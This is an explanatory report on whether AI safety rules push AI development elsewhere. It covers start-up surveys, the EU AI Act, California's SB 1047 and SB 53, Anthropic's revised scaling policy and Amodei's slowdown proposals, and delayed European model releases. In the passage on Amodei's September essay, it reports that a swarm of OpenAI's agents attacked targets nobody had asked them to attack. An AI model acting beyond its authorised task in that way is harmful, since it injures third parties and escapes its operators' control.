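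The start-ups were mainly worried about the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, which have little to do with training frontier models. They expected these duties to cover 33% to 50% of their systems, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%.

Newer surveys have produced higher figures. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* covers a survey of European founders, and IT Brief UK covers one by AVP, a venture capital firm. The newsletter Superintelligence summarises a third, on how European businesses use AI.

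| Survey | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2022 | 113 AI start-ups in the EU | Considering stopping AI development or leaving the EU | 16% |
| ITPro, 2026 | Founders in Europe | Considering moving headquarters because of regulation, or have already done so | 24% |
| IT Brief UK, 2026 | European founders | Would consider moving headquarters to the US for better access to capital | 29% |
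| Superintelligence, 2026 | European start-ups | Would consider leaving Europe to grow their business | 38% |

The two highest figures come from questions that did not mention regulation. The founders AVP surveyed were thinking about money, and the sample was small, at just over 100 across Europe and the United States, according to Startups Magazine's *Europe's startups are hooked on US infrastructure*. The 38% in the last row rises to 51% among the fastest-growing start-ups. An interviewee in AI Magazine (2026) gave what seem to be the same results, but described them as the share who will consider leaving "if these challenges go unresolved". Her remedies included faster government purchasing of AI and easier access to capital, so even she did not treat regulation as the whole problem.

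Far fewer firms move than say they might. *New evidence on startup relocation*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that 3.3% to 4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital relocate, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of similar firms without it. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) finds that about one in ten of the EU's scale-ups (start-ups that have begun to grow quickly) have relocated abroad, around 85% of them to the United States. Its figure may be higher partly because it includes firms that move only a key part of the business, such as the holding company.

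These rates cover all kinds of technology firm and mostly reflect decisions made before the AI Act applied, so they cannot show the Act's effect. The large gap between firms with and without venture capital suggests that investors strongly influence whether a firm moves. According to the Joint Research Centre, the most popular destinations are San Francisco, Boston and New York. California and New York have since passed AI safety laws, though a start-up would be too small for those laws to apply.

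Surveys can be more useful when they ask what firms have already done. In October 2025, The App Association, a trade group that gets more than half its funding from Apple according to Bloomberg, published a survey of small technology companies. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches, and more than a third had removed or weakened features to comply with rules. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, apparently about the same survey, adds that 60% had made no such changes. These answers also come from an interested party, but they describe specific events. They suggest that small firms mostly respond to rules by delaying launches or cutting features.

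Warnings that companies would leave may still have worked. Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025) describes an open letter in which dozens of European start-ups and investors demanded a halt to the AI Act and warned that it would force some companies to relocate. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, but the EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which matter to far more start-ups. Nobody can know how many signatories would have left under the original timetable.

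### OpenAI and the European code of practice

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He was worried that ChatGPT might count as high-risk under a draft of the Act. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the Act, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Two days after his London remarks, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. The company announced a Dublin office that September.

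Altman's threat to leave was conditional, and the law changed before anyone could test it, though critics of the displacement claim often cite it as an empty threat. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been lobbying the Commission to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category by default. The final Act does that and sets separate, lighter duties for such models. OpenAI could live with the Act as passed, but its decision to stay doesn't show whether it would have accepted the draft it had objected to.

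The Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By the start of August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed all of it. Google warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. About a week before Mistral announced it would sign, it had joined dozens of large European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

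Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

The displacement claim is about safety rules in particular, and here the safety chapter met less resistance than the rest. Among the leading American developers, only Meta rejected it. One reason may be that most of them had already published safety policies of the kind the chapter requires, so signing cost them little. Refusing did not free Meta or the Chinese developers from the Act either, since the code is only one way of showing compliance. (Meta has withheld some models from Europe, which is a more serious form of resistance than declining to sign.)

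### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever the company was based, so developers could not avoid it by moving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so Kwon's prediction was never tested.

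Wiener's argument was more convincing about established companies, since none of them would give up California's customers. Kwon's point about entrepreneurs is harder to dismiss. Founders choosing where to start a company may care about a state's reputation as well as its law. But that reputation depends on many things besides AI bills. In July 2024, Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, citing a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. A month later he supported SB 1047.

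Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI asked California to treat any company that had signed the EU's code of practice as complying with the state's rules. OpenAI had already accepted the EU's rules and wanted to avoid a second set, a small example of the Brussels effect.

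OpenAI and Anthropic published the frameworks the law requires, and both still have their headquarters in San Francisco. But in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this. Poor compliance by developers who stay may be a bigger problem for a law like this than relocation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. Its opponents have mostly tried to influence politics rather than relocate. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, picked the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Other developers have supported such laws. Anthropic's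 chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar bill in Illinois, though he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

This record shows only that a light transparency law does not drive frontier developers out of a large market, which few people doubted. It does not show that Kwon was wrong, because SB 53 lacks the audits and the shutdown requirement that made SB 1047 demanding.

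### Clauses about competitors

Several developers have written the displacement argument into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it applies to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks in the world had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

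Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a vaguer version, under which the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic broadened its exceptions over time. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

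This reasoning works better for dangers such as cyberattacks than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model without safeguards, so once such a model is available, a second adds little danger. But each badly controlled system can fail in its own way, and a careless rival doesn't make Anthropic's models safer. None of the clauses makes this distinction clearly.

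The clauses could lead developers to weaken their safeguards in response to each other. If two developers each hold back only as long as the other does, and each suspects the other of having weaker safeguards than it admits, either can cite the other as a reason to relax. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor limits this, but not by much if the competitor's safeguards are very weak. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise, to stop competing with and start helping a careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. Both promises depend on how careful the rival is, as does the displacement claim.

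### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The policy's third version removed that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts several of the most demanding measures in the second group.

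Anthropic gave reasons besides the fear that less careful developers would set the pace. Tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved more slowly than the company expected when it wrote the first version of its policy. A single company probably couldn't put some of the strongest security measures in place without government help. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

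The company added commitments to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its safety work. It also kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. This fits the displacement argument closely, since only a developer with a sufficient lead can slow down without letting another overtake it.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found the change understandable but saw it as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Other critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when competitors are pressing ahead, because that is when a company is tempted to break it. They argued that if Anthropic expected to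 keep the promise only while everyone else slowed down too, it should have said so from the start. Anthropic had hinted at this condition in the 2024 exception, though it put that exception in a footnote.

Anthropic believes that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practice, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to this strategy as a whole. He argues that it also draws the others into a faster race for capability, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to make the trade worthwhile. If he is right, the calculation behind the February change leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals' speed. Whether Anthropic has that effect is no easier to test than whether a rule causes displacement.

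### What Amodei asked of governments

Anthropic weakened a promise about its own conduct because of the displacement argument. But Amodei has concluded that if a company that holds back alone is overtaken, governments should legally bind its competitors too.

His requests grew during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the dangers, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view that laws should begin with transparency. By June he thought this was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computation for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release that failed. (For open-weight models, everything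 would depend on the testing before release.)

In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. His plan has three parts:

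1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where antitrust law stands in the way.
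3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Altman agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his promise that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. But part of the industry had not joined, as Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, and Leicht thinks a single large defector would leave almost as much risk as before. They conclude that the government would have to write the agreement into law, which President Trump had shown no interest in doing.

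In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports Amodei's reply to the worry about China, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves this way only when enmity is at its highest, so Amodei's limit depends on the assumption that Chinese developers would take almost any risk to win.

The limit also makes the plan depend on the size of the lead. If the lead were nine months, for example, the United States could not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for unless China also slowed down. He therefore wants to slow China's progress. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use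 of data centres abroad. These controls are meant to lower the leakage rate in the break-even condition.

The argument's weakest premise is that the beneficiaries would be less careful. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet the main incident in the same essay happened at an American company, and Amodei says that similar, less severe ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard objects instead that Amodei never explains which capabilities a Chinese lead would involve, or how a lead in models would turn into military dominance.

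Amodei's proposals deserve the same suspicion as the surveys, since Anthropic would gain from some of them. Chip restrictions on China hold back Anthropic's competitors, and Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Stan cites, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company had already called for tighter export controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

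In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a precedent for his evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly addresses that last point. In it, he reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and proposes a law that would require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. Some of his proposals would cost Anthropic money. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness,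 even when they have followed the rules.

He still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. So he accepts the displacement claim for a total stop but denies it for a moderate slowdown. That position is coherent if the American lead is large enough, and Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of the company, agrees that the lead is large enough. Others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think any slowdown concedes too much.

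The chip controls may make the third part of the plan harder to achieve. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, and the foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to get both sides to slow down. On this view the controls are most useful as something to bargain away, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two countries negotiate. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. During a state visit that September, the two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

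## AI models released late or withheld in Europe

Companies can respond to European rules by releasing a model in the United States and bringing it to Europe later, or never. Anyone can check release dates, so this response is easier to measure than most. But it is displacement only if Europeans use another supplier's model instead.

### A count of 375 releases

The fullest record is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which John Lidiard and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published in June 2026. They collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all. For each late or withheld model, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

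Lidiard and colleagues found that 11% of the releases came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK. These shares amount to about 41 cases in the EU and 27 in the UK, which add up to the 68 cases whose causes they assessed, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice. They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. At most 27 of the 56 were in the UK, so at least 29 were in the EU. If the attributions are right, regulation delayed or blocked between 8% and 11% of the releases in the EU.

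Release dates are more reliable than the causes given for delays. Much of the public evidence about why a company delayed a product comes from the company itself, which would usually rather blame a regulator than admit it was short of chips. Choosing one main cause also hides cases in which a company had several reasons to wait.

Counting every release equally makes the delays look more important for frontier AI than they were. Lidiard and colleagues also looked at whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The UK never waited for the top model, and the EU waited only for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which took 71 days to reach the web app there, although programmers in the EU could use it immediately.

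Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. The way the EU calculates fines may help explain this. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a commentary from a Washington think tank critical of the Act, Nagrath (2026) points out that the Act bases fines on a company's worldwide turnover, including business unrelated to AI. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. The Act's 3% limit for general-purpose models would allow a fine of about $8.5 billion, almost two thirds of that AI revenue.

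European data protection law likewise allows fines of up to 4% of a company's turnover. Meta gave its Llama models away, so a European launch would have earned it little directly while risking a fine based on turnover that included all its advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they lose more revenue by staying out of Europe.

Delays became rarer over time. Lidiard and colleagues suggest this happened because the companies built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators made their expectations clearer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK. That is encouraging but could partly be luck. At the average pace of the whole period, the four companies would have released about 20 models in those months. If each had an independent 11% chance of being late, there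 would be about a one in ten chance that none was. The companies probably released more than 20, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Comparing European release dates with American ones also misses some effects of European rules. If a company delayed a model everywhere until it met European requirements, customers outside Europe would wait too, and the dates would show no gap.

### Which law caused the delays

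These delays involved several quite different laws, most of which have little to do with catastrophic risk, but people often blame all the delays on European regulation in general. Fortune (2025), for example, listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as products held back by Europe's strict legal environment.

Lidiard and colleagues mainly blame data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using information about identifiable people. Developers train their models on huge collections of text and pictures, many about such people, and for several years regulators had not settled what the law required of developers. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only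 models, perhaps partly because a photograph or voice recording can identify someone without a name attached.

The UK kept nearly the same data protection law after it left the EU but had fewer delays. Lidiard and colleagues think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Judith Arnal, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, likewise argues that the way the GDPR is implemented, rather than the regulation itself, is holding back innovation. If they are right, lawmakers could avoid many of the delays without lowering the standard of protection.

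In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own. Apple said that complying could force it to weaken the security of its devices. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Apple's models were far from the frontier, and the dispute was about market power.

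Lidiard and colleagues found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of their data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports their warning that enforcement could create barriers later. The finding therefore shows that companies kept releasing models when breaking the rules carried no penalty, but it is weak evidence of what they will do now that the Commission can fine them.

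The law may also change in ways that affect release dates. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI, but that a review of copyright law could make the newest models harder to obtain. She quotes Lidiard, who wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

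### Bard, Llama and Claude 3 Opus

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and the UK in March 2023. It planned to launch in the EU that June, but the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in Europe, said Google had not given it enough information about the chatbot's effects on privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, 114 days after the first release, after giving users more information and more control over their data. It also promised to report back to the regulator after three months. Most Europeans could use ChatGPT during the delay.

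Meta's dispute lasted longer. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked it to delay training its models on the public posts of European adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused its plans in both the EU and the UK. In September, after talks with the British regulator, it announced that it would resume in the UK. In the EU, it waited for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators. The board issued its opinion in December, and Meta began training on EU posts in May 2025. Arnal treats this as the clearest example of nearly identical laws producing different delays.

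In July 2024, during this dispute, Meta said that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, in the EU. It told reporters that the problem was data protection, not the AI Act. When the models came out that September as part of Llama 3.2, the licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there, though they could still use products built elsewhere with the models. The text-only models were not restricted in this way. Every Llama 4 model released in April 2025 could handle images, so the same restriction covered the whole family.

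No regulator had prohibited Meta from releasing these models. Google released Gemma 3, an open-weight model that also handles images, in Europe in March 2025 under the same laws. Meta evidently judged the risk differently, and it may also have hoped that withholding its models would put pressure on regulators. The law made Meta more reluctant to release its models but did not forbid it, so the case counts as regulatory displacement only in a loose sense.

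Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 and opened its Claude web app to people in the EU on 14 May. European programmers and companies could build Opus into their own products throughout the 71-day delay, so the obstacle must have concerned the consumer service rather than the sale of the model. The delay ended before the AI Act entered into force.

| Product | Wait in the UK after the American release | Wait in the EU | Main legal issue |
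|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | None | 114 days | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2023 | About a year | About a year and a half | Data protection |
| Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | None | 71 days | Probably data protection |
| Llama 3.2 image models, 2024 | None | Withheld | Data protection |
| Muse agent, 2026 | 77 days | 90 days | Unclear |

### Since enforcement began

Meta's Muse, an agent that carries out tasks such as drafting emails, planning trips and filling in forms, is the clearest case of a delayed release since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Meta announced it in the United States on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). A month later it was still available only there and in Canada (Ogouchi, *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure*, 2026). It reached the UK on 24 November (Clifton, *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, 2026). It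 reached the EU on 7 December, when Levytam found it in the German, French and Italian app stores (*Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU*, 2026).

The UK has no law like the AI Act and waited only 13 days less than the EU, so the timing alone doesn't show that the Act caused the delay. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reports that Meta revised its terms of use in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which also protects consumers, and made a voluntary monitoring commitment to the data regulator.

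*Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026) reports that in late November the European Commission confirmed that Meta had announced the launch, but did not approve the launch itself. Muse is also not currently one of the core services that the Digital Markets Act regulates most heavily, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Privacy and consumer law are more likely reasons for the delay than the AI Act, because an agent that reads people's email and spends their money raises questions under both. Meta may also have wanted to launch in a few countries at a time.

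Europe also waited for Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations. In June, the company agreed in principle to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners. That access did not include the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

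OpenAI gave ENISA access much sooner. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about the model's cyber capabilities, and the agency had access within about a week, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. Both companies faced the same European law, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the wait for Mythos also coincided with the American export order of June 2026. Lidiard and colleagues, whose data end just before that order, conclude that American national security concerns may now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

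The wait for Mythos could make Europe less safe even if nobody switched to a careless supplier. An agency that cannot use the best tool for finding security flaws will find fewer of them, while attackers may soon have something similar. A rule that kept such models out of Europe would have the same effect.

Another reason the AI Act has not delayed more releases is that some developers apparently prefer to release a model in Europe and risk breaking the rules rather than hold it back. On the day enforcement began, the Irish research group AIAL had found 39 of the training-data summaries that the Act requires and counted 20 as still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Several of the published ones were very hard to find. As long as developers face little penalty for this, the Act will cause little displacement, but its requirements will also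 achieve less. The summaries mostly serve copyright holders and researchers, so missing ones do not show that developers also neglect their safety duties.

### What Europeans used instead

American chatbots had more than 95% of European chatbot traffic in 2025 and Chinese ones had 0.03%, according to figures Nagrath takes from StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic. She also cites a report by the technology news site heise that more than 76% of German companies using AI relied on American models, 2% on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese. European developers did not gain much either, and heise reported in its headline that EU AI "plays no role" in German companies.

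These figures make it unlikely that delays sent many Europeans to Chinese chatbots. If the delays had permanently moved even 1% of European traffic to them, the chatbots' share would have been more than thirty times larger than it was. The simplest explanation is that when one American company holds back a product, its American competitors can usually offer something similar. Nagrath cites a count by the research group Epoch AI in which seven of the twelve developers likely to have trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk were American and only one was European.

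However, the StatCounter figures miss a lot of AI use because they count only visits that chatbots send to other websites. They leave out companies that run an open-weight model on their own computers and programmers who build products on a model without showing its name. Chinese models are much more popular in those markets, as their share of OpenRouter's traffic shows. The German survey probably catches some of this use, but a company may not know which model its software supplier has chosen.

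Both sets of figures also cover a single period. A good test would compare the EU with the UK during one of the delays. For example, if more people in the EU than in the UK had turned to other chatbots during the 71 days before Claude's web app arrived, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much use the delay shifted to those chatbots. Which chatbots people chose would then help show whether the shift increased risk.

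Italy provides a partial test. In March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and found a large increase in Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Some users evidently kept using ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country. ChatGPT had few good alternatives at the time, so Italians might behave differently today.

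European data protection law restricts Chinese suppliers too. In January 2025, the same Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and in June the Berlin data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful. Such market-access rules can reduce displacement because they also apply to the suppliers users might switch to. But they work much better against an app than against a model that people can download and run themselves.

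The delay of Llama's image models is therefore the one most likely to have moved Europeans to a Chinese supplier. In September 2024, a small company in Germany could not get a licence for them from Meta, but it could download Pixtral from the French developer Mistral or Qwen2-VL from Alibaba, both released within the previous month. Some companies surely chose Qwen, but it is unclear how many, or whether they would have chosen it anyway. The change in risk was probably small, since Meta's models were also open-weight and all three were well behind the frontier.

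For most of the other products, Europeans probably waited, used another American service, or did both. None of these choices required a less careful supplier. But most of the delays lasted months and affected one company at a time. If several American developers withheld their best models for years, waiting would be much less attractive and the remaining American alternatives would be weaker, so Chinese open-weight models would be a more obvious choice.

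## Whether AI development has left the European Union

Late product launches affect what Europeans can use, but a larger worry is that the laboratories, money and researchers behind them have gone elsewhere. Many people blame the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and its first obligations took effect in February 2025. If the Act drove work away, Europe's position should have worsened after one of those dates, and by more than other causes can explain.

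### Investment

The longest series comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). It covers private investment in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The 2024 figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the 2025 figures from its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the rest from earlier editions. Europe includes the UK throughout.

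| Year | Stage of the AI Act | US investment, $ billion | European investment, $ billion | European investment per $100 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not yet proposed | 23.6 | 4.0 | $17 |
| 2022 | Under negotiation | 47.4 | 11.0 | $23 |
| 2023 | Agreed in December | 67.2 | 11.0 | $16 |
| 2024 | In force from August | 109.1 | 19.4 | $18 |
| 2025 | First duties apply | 285.9 | 20.9 | $7 |

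Europe was already far behind the United States in 2020. The relative gap stayed roughly the same until 2024, while politicians negotiated and passed the Act, and widened sharply only in 2025.

That timing fits the displacement claim, but European investment still rose by about 7% in 2025, while American investment rose by 160%. Much of the American money went into a few very large deals. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was almost twice as large as all private AI investment in Europe that year. The Act could explain the change in the ratio only if much of this money would otherwise have gone to European companies, and hardly anyone thinks OpenAI would have moved to Europe without the Act.

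European investment grew slowly partly by chance, because a few large deals can shift the total. Investment in Sweden fell from $4.3 billion to $1.0 billion, while it nearly doubled in Germany and rose by two thirds in France. Without Sweden and the UK, European investment grew by about 33%, slightly faster than the UK's 31%. The UK is a useful comparison because it has no law like the AI Act, although British companies that sell in the EU must also comply with the Act. If the Act had badly frightened investors, investment should have grown faster in the UK than in the rest of Europe in 2025, but it did so only if Sweden is included.

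Other data make the EU look weaker. Szczepanski (2026), in *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital*, reports OECD figures in which the whole EU attracted barely as much AI venture capital in 2025 as the UK alone. The OECD counts a narrower kind of investment, which may explain why the datasets differ. The British lead is also long-standing. According to Stanford HAI, British AI companies have raised $34.1 billion since 2013, more than German and French companies combined.

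European investors do not seem to be abandoning local AI companies. S&P Global (2026) found that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU increased their investment in these companies by 83% in 2025, to $6.8 billion, although they made fewer deals. Europe-based firms also put more money into local AI companies than into American ones.

The true gap is wider than these figures show. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains that the Stanford series excludes listed companies and companies' spending on their own research and data centres. Google, Microsoft and Amazon therefore barely appear in it.

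### Models

Counts of notable AI models seem to support the displacement claim more strongly. The AI Index counted 61 notable models from the United States in 2023, 21 from the EU and 15 from China. For 2024, AIhub (2025) gives the Stanford figures as 40 for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe. In 2025, the United States had 50, China had 30 and Europe had two, one French and one British. European models almost disappeared from the list during the years in which the Act was agreed and came into force.

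But the British total fell too, from four in 2023 to one in 2025, without any comparable law. The counts are also less reliable than they look. They come from a database that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for their performance, historical importance or citations, and Epoch keeps adding older models. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new models fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025. China had 30 models in 2025, so its total can have fallen only if the database now lists more than 30 for 2024, at least double the number first published. Comparing one year's edition with the next can therefore show a rise or fall that never happened.

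Some of the European decline is surely real, and the cost of training is a good explanation for it. The 2024 edition of the AI Index estimated that the computing power used for training cost about $900 for the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A university can afford the first sum. As late as 2022, a university group in Munich did most of the research behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, but in 2025 companies produced 87 of the notable models and universities produced one. Europe had strong universities and few rich AI companies, so it lost more than the United States when models became expensive.

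According to the technology investor Prosus, Mistral was the only European company to release a notable language model in 2024. The American lead began well before then. Nagrath cites the Draghi report, a 2024 study of the European economy, which found that 70% of foundation models (large models that others can adapt) since 2017 came from the United States.

### Computing power and researchers

Europe's share of computing power was small before anyone proposed the Act. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that at the start of 2019 the United States had about 70% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 20%, which left 10% for everyone else. In March 2025, the shares were 75% and 15%, so everyone else still had 10%. The data are patchy, especially for China around 2022, but they make a large European loss unlikely.

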